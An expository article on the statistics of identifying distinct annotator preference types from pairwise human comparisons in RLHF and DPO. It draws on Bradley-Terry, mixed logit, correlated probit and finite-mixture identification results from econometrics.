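# When Can Distinct Preference Types Be Identified from Pairwise Human Comparisons?

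## What does it mean to identify preference types?

Companies train AI chat systems partly on human comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many of these marks into a score, called the reward, which the system then learns to maximise. Annotators often disagree, partly through chance or inattention and perhaps partly because different groups of people want different things. A preference type is a group of people who share one reward function, meaning one rule for scoring responses. Econometricians call it a latent class. The identification question is whether comparison data can reveal the types, their preferences and their shares of the population. Economists and statisticians worked on this question long before anyone trained a language model this way.

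Suppose half the annotators in a population prefer short answers and half prefer long ones. Shown a short and a long answer that are otherwise identical, annotators in the first half pick the short one 90 percent of the time, and those in the second half pick it 10 percent of the time. In a second population, nobody cares about length and everyone picks at random. Both populations split 50/50 on this pair and on pairs of any other lengths, because the opposing preferences in the first population cancel out. An analyst who sees only the totals cannot tell the two populations apart. This matters in practice because offering both short and long answers would serve the first population better but make no difference to the second.

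*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a version of this example to prove that one two-way comparison per person cannot reveal the types in general. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the closely related problem of whether observed disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, ties that a forced choice hides, or both.

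### Random utility and the Bradley-Terry model

Most of the theory starts from random utility. A person assigns each option a utility, with a systematic part and a random part, and picks the option with the higher total. The analyst sees the choice but not the utilities. In RLHF, the systematic part is called the reward.

If the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve. The result is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

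P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A reward difference of 0 gives a 50 percent chance of preferring A, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and the 90 percent in the example corresponds to a difference of about 2.2. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the model's statistics and its several derivations.

For proofs, authors usually assume that the reward is linear in features of the prompt and response:

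r(x,y) = β·ψ(x,y).

Here ψ(x,y) is a list of measured features, such as length, accuracy or politeness, and β is a list of weights, one per feature. Someone who likes brevity has a negative weight on length. Only the difference ψ(x,A) − ψ(x,B) affects the choice, so fitting β amounts to logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

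The running example, from the PRISM dataset of human feedback, shows why a single comparison gives little information about β. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was more accurate, longer and more cautious than the first. A positive weight on any of those features would explain the choice. Separating their effects requires comparisons in which the features vary independently, and real reward models have far more than three features. The internal representation that serves as ψ has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3.

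### Why RLHF and DPO fit one reward

Standard RLHF begins by fine-tuning a language model on good demonstrations. Annotators then compare pairs of its responses, and developers fit a reward model r by minimising

−E[log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))],

where y_w is the response the annotator preferred, y_l is the other one, and E averages over the dataset. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

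Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through the algebra. The penalised problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy π multiplies the fine-tuned model's probabilities π_ref by exp(r/λ) and rescales them to sum to one, with λ the weight on the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

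r(x,y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling constant. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses. The Bradley-Terry loss then becomes a loss on the language model itself:

−E[log σ(λ log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − λ log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])].

Neither standard loss has a term for who made the comparison, so even when a dataset records the annotator, both losses treat all the comparisons as noisy readings of one reward. This assumption is partly inherited from Bradley and Terry and partly a convenience, since reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximise and the developer usually wants a single model.

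Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, when annotators do differ, the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the actual preference shares. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. Suppose 60 percent of annotators are the type from the example that prefers short answers, and 40 percent are the type that prefers long ones. The short answer then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 percent of the time, and the fitted reward difference is about 0.3 in its favour. Each type's own reward difference is 2.2, in opposite directions, so the fitted model's weak preference for short answers matches neither type.

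### Mixed logit and latent class logit

The natural repair is to let β differ between people. A mixed logit model does this by drawing each person's β from a taste distribution f, the distribution of reward parameters across the population. Writing Δ for the feature difference ψ(x,A) − ψ(x,B), the share of people who prefer A is

P(A ≻ B | x) = ∫ σ(β·Δ) f(β) dβ.

If the population consists of K types, with weights β_1, …, β_K and shares p_1, …, p_K that are positive and sum to one, the integral becomes a sum:

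P(A ≻ B | x) = p_1 σ(β_1·Δ) + p_2 σ(β_2·Δ) + … + p_K σ(β_K·Δ).

This is a latent class logit, in which the taste distribution is a list of types and their shares. With two types and ten features, the model has 21 unknowns: ten weights for each type and one free share. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze", even though the formula looks simple.

The shares in the formula do not change with the prompt, which assumes that every type sees the same mix of prompts and responses. This is reasonable when a company assigns prompts at random, but much less so when people write their own. The finite list of types is also an approximation. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that real preferences most likely lie on a spectrum, but defend types as a standard simplification that makes results easier to interpret. Some other mixed logits have no types. *MixDPO* (2026)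 describes a version of DPO with a random coefficient for the strength of preference, so people vary in how sharply they respond to a reward difference.

Mixed logit predates RLHF by decades. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, begin the history with Louis Thurstone's research on food preferences in the 1920s. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden developed the economic theory of random utility and used it to forecast ridership on the Bay Area's BART rail system before it was built, while marketers used choice models to predict demand for products that would be expensive to produce. These early models gave everyone the same coefficients. McFadden and Train (2000) credit the mixed version to two 1980 papers, one by Boyd and Mellman and one by Cardell and Dunbar, both on the American car market, where buyers differ in what they will pay for fuel economy. The integral rarely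 has a closed form, so the model became fully usable only with simulation methods, the subject of the textbook that contains Train's chapter *Mixed Logit* (2010). McFadden and Train also proved that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model, given suitable variables and a suitable taste distribution. RLHF first used the plain logit, as the Bradley-Terry reward model. Mixing, and the econometric results on when the mixture can be identified, entered the alignment literature later, through work such as that of Chidambaram and colleagues. Rawat describes the econometric side of this literature as still at the working-paper stage.

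An approximation theorem, however, shows only that some taste distribution will fit the choices. Other distributions might fit them equally well, so the theorem does not establish identification.

### Identified, generically identified, and the identified set

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) counts more than two dozen uses of the word "identification" in econometrics and reduces them to one idea. If we had unlimited data of the kind we actually collect, we would know exactly every probability the data could reveal. Two parameter values are observationally equivalent if they produce the same probabilities. A parameter is identified if no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. The two populations at the start, one divided and one indifferent, are observationally equivalent when the data are vote totals.

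A taste distribution is identified when any two different distributions imply different choice probabilities for at least one set of responses. One such set is enough in theory, but in practice the annotators must have seen it. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly warns that in ordinary reward models, utilities are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If annotators compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, the data do not determine the value of a poem relative to a program.

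Even when a parameter is not identified, the exact probabilities can still rule out some of its values. The identified set consists of all parameter values that fit those probabilities. Lewbel gives the example of a survey that records only what fraction of their budget people spend on food. If the average is 30 percent, the average for clothing must lie between 0 and 70 percent, and the survey cannot narrow that range further. In the example with short and long answers, the identified set includes the evenly divided population, the indifferent one, and blends of the two, such as 30 percent on each side and 40 percent guessing. The chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a given answer to another is the same throughout the set, so it is identified even though the types are not.

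Generic identification falls between full identification and none. It means that the parameter is identified for all values except a set of measure zero. Lewbel suggests imagining that the true value is drawn at random, with every value equally likely. Under generic identification, the chance of drawing an unidentified value is zero. Generic identification is often much easier to prove than identification everywhere, but the exceptional values may be ones that people care about. For example, populations with two camps of exactly equal size and exactly opposite tastes are a set of measure zero among all two-type populations. Values close to the exceptional ones also cause problems. Lewbel quotes a 1983 conjecture by the econometrician Denis Sargan that an almost unidentifiable model behaves, in finite samples, much like an unidentifiable one.

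Identification therefore comes before estimation. It concerns what could be learned from infinite data, whereas estimation concerns how close a finite sample comes to that. With 100 comparisons of a short answer and a long one, an analyst knows the split to within about 10 percentage points. With a million, the margin is a tenth of a point, but the larger sample still only shows that the split is 50/50, not which population produced it. A clustering algorithm set to find two types will return two types whether or not the data determine them, and it will give no warning when they don't. A parameter can also be identified in theory but need a larger sample than is practical to collect before it can be estimated precisely.

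### Labels, location and scale

Some ambiguities remain however good the data are, and the simplest is label switching. Whether we call people who prefer short answers type 1 and those who prefer long answers type 2, or the reverse, makes no observable difference. With K types there are K! equivalent numberings, so four types have 24. Identification for mixtures is therefore usually defined as uniqueness up to relabelling. Label switching still causes trouble in computation, because two runs of the same algorithm may number the types differently, and averaging "type 1" over the runs would then combine different groups of people. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem when they score their method by matching each true group with the fitted model that serves it best.

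Rewards also have no fixed location. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every reward difference, and so every choice probability, unchanged. The term λ log Z(x) that drops out of DPO is a constant of this kind. Analysts fix the constant by convention, for instance by giving one reference response a reward of zero. With several types, each type has its own free constant for each prompt, so we can learn from comparisons how each type ranks the responses and by what margin, but not whether one type is happier with a response than another type is.

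The margin in turn depends on a choice of scale. Doubling both a person's rewards and the random part of their utility leaves every choice unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model sets the scale by fixing the size of the noise, so β measures preferences in units of noise. A type with weights twice as large may care twice as much, or may care equally and have half as much noise in its answers.

Lewbel calls a restriction such as fixing the noise a free normalization when it doesn't affect the quantities of interest. Fixing the noise is free for predicting choices but not for adding up rewards across types, because a policy that maximises the average reward would then give extra weight to people who answer consistently. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) makes the related point that combining people's preferences into one reward requires some measure of how strong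 those preferences are, and tries to infer this from how long annotators take to decide.

### Three formats of comparison data

Even with unlimited data, what can be learned about preferences depends on what each annotator does and what the dataset records. A comparison is anonymous if it can't be linked to any other comparison by the same person. For each prompt and pair of responses, any number of anonymous comparisons can reveal only the share of people who prefer the first response to the second.

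Linked comparisons are several comparisons known to come from the same person, which econometricians call panel data. With them, we can measure how often each pattern of answers occurs. If a person's weights stay the same throughout and the random parts are independent, the probability that a person of type k gives a particular pair of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer. The frequency of that pair in the population is the average of these products across types, weighted by the shares p_k. People who chose the short answer once are more likely to choose it again, because they are disproportionately people who like short answers.

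In a ternary choice, a person picks the best of three responses. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to this case, a person of type k picks response y with probability exp(β_k·ψ(x,y)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all available responses. The model treats a full ranking as a series of such choices, each made from the responses not yet ranked. Ternary choices can also be anonymous, because the person doesn't have to return for a second question.

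The table applies the three formats to the populations introduced at the start. For the ternary choice, it adds a medium-length answer. Everyone's reward for this answer is halfway between their rewards for the short and long answers.

| What the analyst observes | Half prefer short, half prefer long | Everyone guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comparison: share picking short over long | 50% | 50% |
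| Two linked comparisons: share picking short both times | 41% | 25% |
| Ternary choice: share picking medium | 23% | 33% |

The second and third formats separate these two populations, but this does not show that either format identifies every taste distribution. That would require telling apart every possible pair of distributions.

The formats also differ in how easy they are to obtain. Some methods require data that links each comparison to its annotator. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one such method, low-rank reward modeling, which represents each annotator as an individual mix of a few shared reward functions. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a platform may collect many comparisons in total but struggle to get repeated ones from any single user. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with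 Heterogeneous Preferences*, large RLHF datasets are often anonymous or contain too few comparisons per labeler to estimate each person's preferences separately.

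## What can be learned when every comparison comes from a different, anonymous person?

An anonymous preference dataset is a pile of records, each with a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. Pukdee and colleagues work out what such a pile contains without assuming any model of how people choose. Write P(x,y,y′) for the probability that a record has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The preference information in the records is then what they call the conditional preference distribution:

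ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x,y,y′) / [P(x,y,y′) + P(x,y′,y)].

This is the share who prefer y among the people who compared y with y′. The records also include how often each pair came up, but that depends on the developer's choices rather than the annotators' preferences. The share is undefined for a pair that nobody compared.

When each person contributes one record, the records are independent draws from one distribution. The probability of a dataset is therefore the product of the probabilities of its records, so searching for patterns across records gives no information beyond how often each record occurs.

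According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), a developer who knows who gave each label can steer the fitted reward to any weighted average of the individual reward parameters by giving some people's labels more weight. With anonymous labels, the developer can only choose which questions to ask. Whatever the choice, the developer can reach at most one reward parameter, leaving aside directions that the questions never test.

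### Two opposite camps

The proof by Chidambaram and colleagues that these shares do not identify the taste distribution takes one line. Suppose half the population has weights β and the other half has −β. Because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the share preferring A to B is

0.5 σ(β·Δ) + 0.5 σ(−β·Δ) = 0.5 σ(β·Δ) + 0.5 [1 − σ(β·Δ)] = 0.5,

where Δ is again the feature difference between the two responses. The weights have dropped out. The two camps could disagree mildly or fanatically, about length or about politics, and every pair would still split evenly.

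But the proof is a poor guide to how common the problem is, because it uses the measure-zero case of equal and opposite camps. A 60/40 split or a third camp could plausibly avoid the problem. To find out, we need to know which features of a taste distribution affect the shares.

### A population and its mirror image

The logistic function is one half plus an odd function, meaning a function that changes sign when its argument does:

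σ(t) = 1/2 + h(t), with h(−t) = −h(t).

Putting this into the mixed logit formula gives

P(A ≻ B) = 1/2 + ∫ h(β·Δ) f(β) dβ.

Now replace β by −β throughout the integral. Its value stays the same, but h changes sign and f(β) becomes f(−β), which is the taste distribution of a mirror-image population where everyone has the opposite weights. Averaging the two versions of the integral gives

P(A ≻ B) = 1/2 + ½ ∫ h(β·Δ) [f(β) − f(−β)] dβ.

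So the shares depend on the taste distribution only through the difference between that distribution and its mirror image. Any two distributions with the same difference produce the same share on every pair, including pairs nobody has written yet.

Can the analyst at least recover that difference? Yes, if tastes are bounded and the feature differences in the data fill an open set around zero, meaning that responses differ slightly in every direction and combination. Near zero, h has the power series

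h(t) = t/4 − t³/48 + t⁵/480 − …,

which contains every odd power and no even ones. Averaging over the population,

P(A ≻ B) = 1/2 + E[β·Δ]/4 − E[(β·Δ)³]/48 + ….

If we know the shares on an open set around zero, we know each term of their Taylor series, and these terms give all the odd moments of the taste distribution f, such as its mean and third moments. The difference f(β) − f(−β) has even moments of zero and odd moments twice those of f. We therefore know all the moments of this difference, and if tastes are bounded, those moments determine it.

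Mixed logit shares are real analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. *Real Analytic Discrete Choice Models of Demand* (2024) notes that several earlier identification results rely on this property. If tastes are bounded, the property implies that exact shares on any open patch, however small, determine the shares everywhere. Extrapolating this way from estimated shares would be unreliable, because small errors would grow enormously farther from the patch.

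The power series also shows that the shares identify the average weights E[β], which appear in its first term. The shares do not identify the variance of the weights, the obvious measure of how much people disagree, because it depends on an even moment that the series lacks. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also aims to estimate the average weights, using response times.

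### What 60 percent against 40 percent looks like

Now suppose 60 percent of people have weights β and 40 percent have −β. With x = β·Δ, the share preferring A is

0.6 σ(x) + 0.4 [1 − σ(x)] = 0.4 + 0.2 σ(x).

In a second population, 20 percent have weights β and the other 80 percent are indifferent and guess. The share is

0.2 σ(x) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.2 σ(x).

The formulas are identical, so the types can't be identified under the unequal split either. Of the 60 percent of people with weights β, 40 points can be matched with the remaining 40 percent, who have exactly opposite weights. Together, these 80 percent of the population split evenly on every pair, whatever their weights are.

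The same accounting works for any taste distribution. At each β, take the smaller of f(β) and f(−β). Together these amounts make up the matched part of the population, the people whose exact opposites are also present. What remains is the excess, which equals f(β) − f(−β) wherever that is positive. The shares identify the excess, because they identify the difference. They also identify the size of the matched part, which is one minus the size of the excess. About its composition they reveal only that it is symmetric. The identified set is therefore the excess plus any symmetric group of the right size. These four populations all belong to the same set:

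| Prefer short | Prefer long | Everyone else | Variance of the length weight (weights of ±1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | nobody | 0.96 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% indifferent | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0% | 80% indifferent | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0% | 40% want a warm tone, 40% a plain one | 0.16 |

Even the number of types differs between rows of the table. An analyst with exact shares could still conclude that between 20 and 60 percent of people prefer short answers with weights β, and that between 0 and 40 percent have weights −β. The variance is at least 0.16 and has no upper limit, because the matched part could consist of two opposing groups with far stronger preferences than these.

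The shares also rule out a population with a single type. The short answer never wins more than 60 percent of the time, however large the difference in length. If everyone belonged to one type that cared about length at all, that share would approach 100 percent. Pukdee and colleagues give a test that doesn't need extreme pairs. A set of shares fits some Bradley-Terry model only if the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Take a medium answer halfway between the short and the long one, with each type's reward difference between short and long set at 2.2, as before. The short answer beats the medium one 55 percent of the time, and the medium one beats the long one equally often. The odds are 1.22 in each case, so a Bradley-Terry model would have the short answer beat the long one 59.9 percent of the time, but the actual figure is 58 percent. Anonymous data can thus show that one reward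 doesn't fit, although the test can't detect two equal groups with opposite preferences, because their combined shares are the same as if everyone were guessing.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the developer's goal. All four populations have the same average weights, so a developer who maximises average reward would make the same choice for each. (An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit does not quite recover that average. In the 60/40 population, the average reward difference between the short and long answers is 0.44, but the fitted difference is 0.3.) A developer who worries about the worst-off group cannot tell from the comparisons which choice to make, because making short answers the default goes against the preferences of 40 percent of people in the first population and nobody in the third.

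### When opposites are missing

If no part of the population has an exact opposite, the excess is the whole population. Nobody is left to form a symmetric group, so the shares identify the taste distribution completely, even when the alternatives can have any number of types. One example is a population with a single type and nonzero weights. A more useful example is a population whose members disagree about some things but agree on the direction of at least one.

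Suppose everyone has a weight of 2.2 on accuracy, half have a weight of 2.2 on brevity, and the other half have −2.2. The two halves are opposed on length but they are not opposites, because the opposite of a person who likes short, accurate answers is a person who likes long, inaccurate ones. Compare this with a population that values accuracy just as much and doesn't care about length:

| First response is | Divided on length | Indifferent to length |
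|---|---|---|
| Shorter, equally accurate | 50% | 50% |
| More accurate, equally long | 90% | 90% |
| More accurate and shorter | 74% | 90% |

In the bottom row, half of the divided population has two reasons to choose the first response and does so 99 percent of the time. For the other half, the reasons cancel, and they choose each response half the time. The third-order term of the power series contains the accuracy weight multiplied by the square of the brevity weight. That square is positive in both camps, so it does not cancel between them. Pairs that differ in only one feature would never reveal the division.

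No single reward can produce the left-hand column. If there were one, the top row would imply that equally accurate answers have equal rewards, and the middle row would then imply 90 percent in the bottom row. This inference relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that the noise is the same for every pair. If people find it harder to judge responses that differ in two ways, a population with only one preference type could show a similar dip below 90 percent.

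Econometricians proved results of this kind without assuming a logistic curve. Ichimura and Thompson (1993), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of a Binary Choice Model with Random Coefficients*, studied yes-or-no choices in which each person's coefficients, including their random noise, come from an unknown distribution. The only restriction is that this distribution must not depend on the options' features. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, describe the same problem geometrically. Only the direction of a person's coefficients affects a yes-or-no choice, so each person can be represented as a point on a sphere. Each choice situation cuts the sphere in half through its centre, and the share answering yes is the fraction of people on one side. Opposite points fall on different sides of the cut, so if a group is spread symmetrically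 about the centre, half of it answers yes wherever the cut falls.

Ichimura and Thompson's non-identification theorem uses this symmetry. They start with a distribution that has at least some density everywhere on the sphere, then add a small symmetric perturbation. The perturbation raises the density at some pairs of opposite points and lowers it at others, so that the total change over any half-sphere is zero and every share stays the same.

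Their positive theorem requires the analyst to know the sign of one coefficient. In economics this is usually the price coefficient, because hardly anyone prefers to pay more for the same thing. The published version, *Maximum likelihood estimation of a binary choice model with random coefficients* (1998), requires only that everyone's coefficients lie in one half of the sphere, and the analyst need not know which half. Gautier and Kitamura give the recovery formula under that condition. It takes the difference between the distribution and its mirror image, keeps it where it is positive (the excess from the accounting above), and sets the density to zero elsewhere. They also point out that the condition can be tested, since the data identify the difference whether or not the condition holds.

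Accuracy might play the role of price in RLHF. If nobody prefers the less accurate of two otherwise identical answers, the taste distribution lies in a half-space and contains no two opposite tastes. Ichimura and Thompson note that a known sign has an observable consequence. Here, making a response more accurate, with everything else fixed, would never lower the share of annotators who choose it. But for many disputed features, such as tone, politics or how readily a model should refuse, it is hard to name a companion feature that everyone agrees on and annotators can perceive reliably.

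The other requirement is harder to satisfy. Both papers require the features to take every real value, in every combination. Gautier and Kitamura note that this excludes discrete or bounded features, and Ichimura and Thompson add that it excludes features that are functions of one another, such as an interaction term alongside its components. The theorems therefore don't apply directly to RLHF data, where some features are discrete, such as whether an answer contains a factual error, and others are bounded, such as response length. If the analyst assumes a logistic curve, the feature differences only need to cover an open set, but the result then depends on that assumption being correct.

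Ichimura and Thompson also show that when the noise is unrestricted, essentially any covariance matrix of tastes can produce the same shares. Each person's scale is then free, so the coefficients of people who lean in some directions can be stretched, and those of others shrunk, without changing the shares. Ichimura and Thompson conclude that readers should treat the correlations between tastes reported in standard parametric studies with caution.

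### How common are opposites?

With a finite list of types, exact opposites would arise only by coincidence. If half the population has weights β and half has −0.9β, the types are not exact opposites and the choice shares identify both, but only barely. However different two responses are, the share of people choosing either one stays within 1.2 percentage points of 50 percent. Even at the most informative difference between responses, an analyst would need about 7,000 comparisons for a deviation of that size to reach two standard errors, and this would show only that people aren't guessing. Whether a short list of types makes identification possible more generally is a question for the theory of finite mixtures of Bradley-Terry models.

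When tastes vary continuously, a population will normally contain people with opposite tastes. Suppose the weight on a single feature follows a bell curve. (A bell curve is unbounded, but its moments grow slowly enough for the earlier argument to hold.) If the mean is one standard deviation above zero, 32 percent of the population belongs to the matched part. This rises to 62 percent if the mean is half a standard deviation above zero, and to 100 percent if the mean is zero. Adding features on which people lean the same way shrinks the matched part, because two people must be opposite on every feature to match. With ten independent features, each with a mean of half a standard deviation, the matched part falls to 11 percent. Little information is therefore lost to anonymity when people largely agree, and the loss is greatest when they are evenly split on most of what the comparisons test.

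### Rankings without a logit

None of this depends on logistic noise. We can instead assume that each person has a fixed ranking of the responses and always picks the higher-ranked one. This assumption is still general, because mixtures of rankings can produce exactly the same pairwise shares as random utility models, a result that *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits to Block and Marschak (1960).

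Two populations can rank a short, a medium and a long answer differently and still split 50/50 on every pair. For example, in one population, half the people rank them short, medium, long and half rank them long, medium, short. In the other, half rank them medium, short, long and half rank them long, short, medium. The medium answer is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of half the people in the second, so a developer who could offer only two lengths should offer short and long to the first population, and medium and long to the second.

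With three or more items, there are fewer pairwise shares than free numbers in the distribution over rankings. Three items have six possible rankings, so the distribution has five free numbers, but there are only three pairwise shares. Ten items have 3,628,800 rankings and only 45 shares. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that the shares from n items fill a space of n(n−1)/2 dimensions, so none of them is redundant.

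With three items, any two distributions over rankings that have the same three pairwise shares again differ only by trading pairs of opposite rankings for other such pairs. This is not true with four items. *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2025) presents an example due to Peter Fishburn, which can be illustrated with a short and a long correct answer and a short and a long wrong one. Everyone prefers correct answers to wrong ones. In the first population, half the people prefer the short answer when both are correct or both are wrong, and the other half prefer the long one. In the second, half prefer the short answer when both are correct and the long one when both are wrong, and the other half do the reverse. No two of these rankings are opposites, because everyone agrees about correctness. Yet the two populations have the same pairwise shares and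 the same shares for every larger set of options.

Fishburn's two populations differ in whether the same people prefer both the short correct answer and the short wrong one, which anonymous choices can't show. A reward that is linear in accuracy and length excludes the second population by assumption, because it gives each person one weight on length for all answers. The earlier example with accuracy and brevity benefited from both that assumption and the absence of opposites.

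Restricting the rankings in advance can help. Chambers and Turansick discuss single-crossing preferences, where people can be lined up so that opinion on any given pair flips at most once along the line. For the three lengths, the line could contain four groups, who rank them from best to worst as short-medium-long, medium-short-long, medium-long-short and long-medium-short. The share preferring short to medium is the size of the first group. The share preferring short to long is the size of the first two groups together, and the share preferring medium to long is the size of the first three, so subtraction recovers all four. This works even though the first and last groups have opposite rankings. Pairwise shares from n items can never identify the group sizes for a list of more than n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings, and the longest single-crossing lists have exactly that many. However, the list has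 to come from somewhere other than the shares. People's preferred lengths may well fall along a line, but this one leaves out annotators who prefer both short and long answers to medium ones.

### Correlated probit

One could try to avoid this problem by assuming a convenient shape for the taste distribution. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) examines the most familiar shape, the multivariate normal. In its correlated probit model, each person's utilities for n responses are drawn from a multivariate normal distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The covariances describe how people's tastes differ. A positive covariance between two responses means that people who like one more than average tend to like the other more than average too.

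The share who prefer response i to response j is

Φ( (μ_i − μ_j) / √(Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Each pair therefore reveals one ratio, the average utility gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for three or more responses and any μ and Σ of full rank (after they remove the usual freedom of location and scale), infinitely many other values give the same share on every pair. If all the means are equal, every share is 50 percent whatever the covariances are. For unequal means, the proof nudges some of the means and then adjusts the variances and covariances so that every ratio stays put.

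A small example shows how much room this leaves. Fix the utility of response 1 at zero, and suppose that response 2 beats it 84 percent of the time, response 3 beats it 98 percent of the time, and response 3 beats response 2 76 percent of the time. All three models below fit these shares exactly:

| Mean and standard deviation, response 2 | Mean and standard deviation, response 3 | Correlation between the two |
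|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.8 and 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2.2 and 1.1 | −0.30 |

So we can't tell from the shares whether people who like response 2 tend to like response 3, tend to dislike it, or neither. In general, the model has n − 2 more free parameters than there are pairs. This gap remains even when the population mostly agrees, whereas the matched part of a mixed logit population has exceptions in that case. The items here have no features in common, so we have only one number per pair and can't study how the shares change as a feature varies.

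Software will still return a covariance matrix, even though pairwise choices don't identify it. When Cherapanamjeri and colleagues simulated people with uncorrelated utilities and fitted the model to their pairwise choices, it produced correlations that did not exist. With correlated utilities, the result depended on where the fitting algorithm started. They then tested how well each fitted model could use a person's ranking of four options to predict that person's choice between two others. In one simulation with equal means and strong correlations, the model trained on pairs had a median accuracy of 50 percent, no better than guessing, while the same model trained on best-of-three choices, which do identify the matrix, reached 79 percent. With unequal means and the same kind of correlations, both versions reached 95 percent. The pairwise choices still didn't identify the matrix in that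 second simulation, but these predictions didn't need the missing information.

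## Does assuming a small number of types make them identifiable?

The correlated probit has more free parameters than there are pairs of responses, but a model with only a few types can have far fewer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (2022) that with two types and at least five responses, the shares from anonymous comparisons almost always determine both types' preferences and how common each type is. Earlier proofs for similar models relied on extra information, such as several comparisons from the same person or choices among three items.

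The responses in this theorem have no features. Each type simply gives each response a positive score, the exponential of its reward. If type 1 has share p and scores a_i, and type 2 has scores b_i, the share preferring response i to response j is

p · a_i/(a_i + a_j) + (1 − p) · b_i/(b_i + b_j).

Multiplying all of one type's scores by a constant doesn't change that type's choice probabilities, so we can set a_1 = b_1 = 1. The theorem establishes generic identification, meaning that for five or more responses, the exact shares on all pairs determine both the scores and p, up to swapping the two types, except on a set of parameter values of measure zero.

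### A proof by computer algebra

With five responses there are ten shares. In their proof, Zhang and colleagues look for every set of scores and every p that would reproduce these shares. Each share gives one equation, which becomes a polynomial equation when multiplied by its denominators. This could introduce false solutions where a denominator is zero, so they add equations that rule those solutions out.

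The resulting system always has at least two solutions, the true parameters and the same parameters with the types swapped. The proof uses a result from algebraic geometry to show that there are usually no others. If one suitable numerical case has exactly two solutions, and almost every case has at least two, then almost every case has exactly two.

The numerical case must not be exceptional. Zhang and colleagues give the example of (1 − tx)x = 0, which has one solution for x when t = 0 and two for every other t, so checking only t = 0 would give the wrong count. To avoid such cases, they computed a Gröbner basis, a standard rewriting of a polynomial system that makes its solutions easier to count, and chose parameters at which none of its coefficients is zero. They used scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the first type, scores of 1, 8, 9, 3 and 2 for the second, and shares of 30 and 70 percent.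 Using the algebra program Magma, they confirmed that this case has exactly two solutions.

Further responses are easier to add. Once the first five determine p and their own scores, a sixth adds only two unknowns, its score for each type, and five equations. The only nonlinear term in these equations is the product of the two unknowns. Eliminating it leaves linear equations, which have a single solution unless their coefficients are all proportional. The same step works for every later response.

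### Counting unknowns

The number five comes from counting unknowns and choice shares. K types over n responses have K(n − 1) free scores and K − 1 free shares of the population, or Kn − 1 unknowns. The data contain n(n − 1)/2 choice shares. If the unknowns outnumber the choice shares, a typical population belongs to a continuous family of populations that all fit equally well, so the types are not even generically identified. With two types and four responses, there are seven unknowns but only six choice shares.

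| Types | Fewest responses that pass the count | Unknowns | Choice shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 9 | 35 | 36 |
| 5 | 11 | 54 | 55 |

In general, K types need at least 2K + 1 responses to the same prompt. Adding prompts doesn't lower this number if each type's rewards are unrestricted, because every prompt adds new scores to estimate. With two types and four responses per prompt, each prompt adds six choice shares and six unknown scores, which leaves no equation to determine p. Even with five responses per prompt, only the types' population shares connect one prompt to the next, so if each type makes up exactly half the population, we could learn the two sets of preferences on each prompt but not which sets belong to the same type across prompts.

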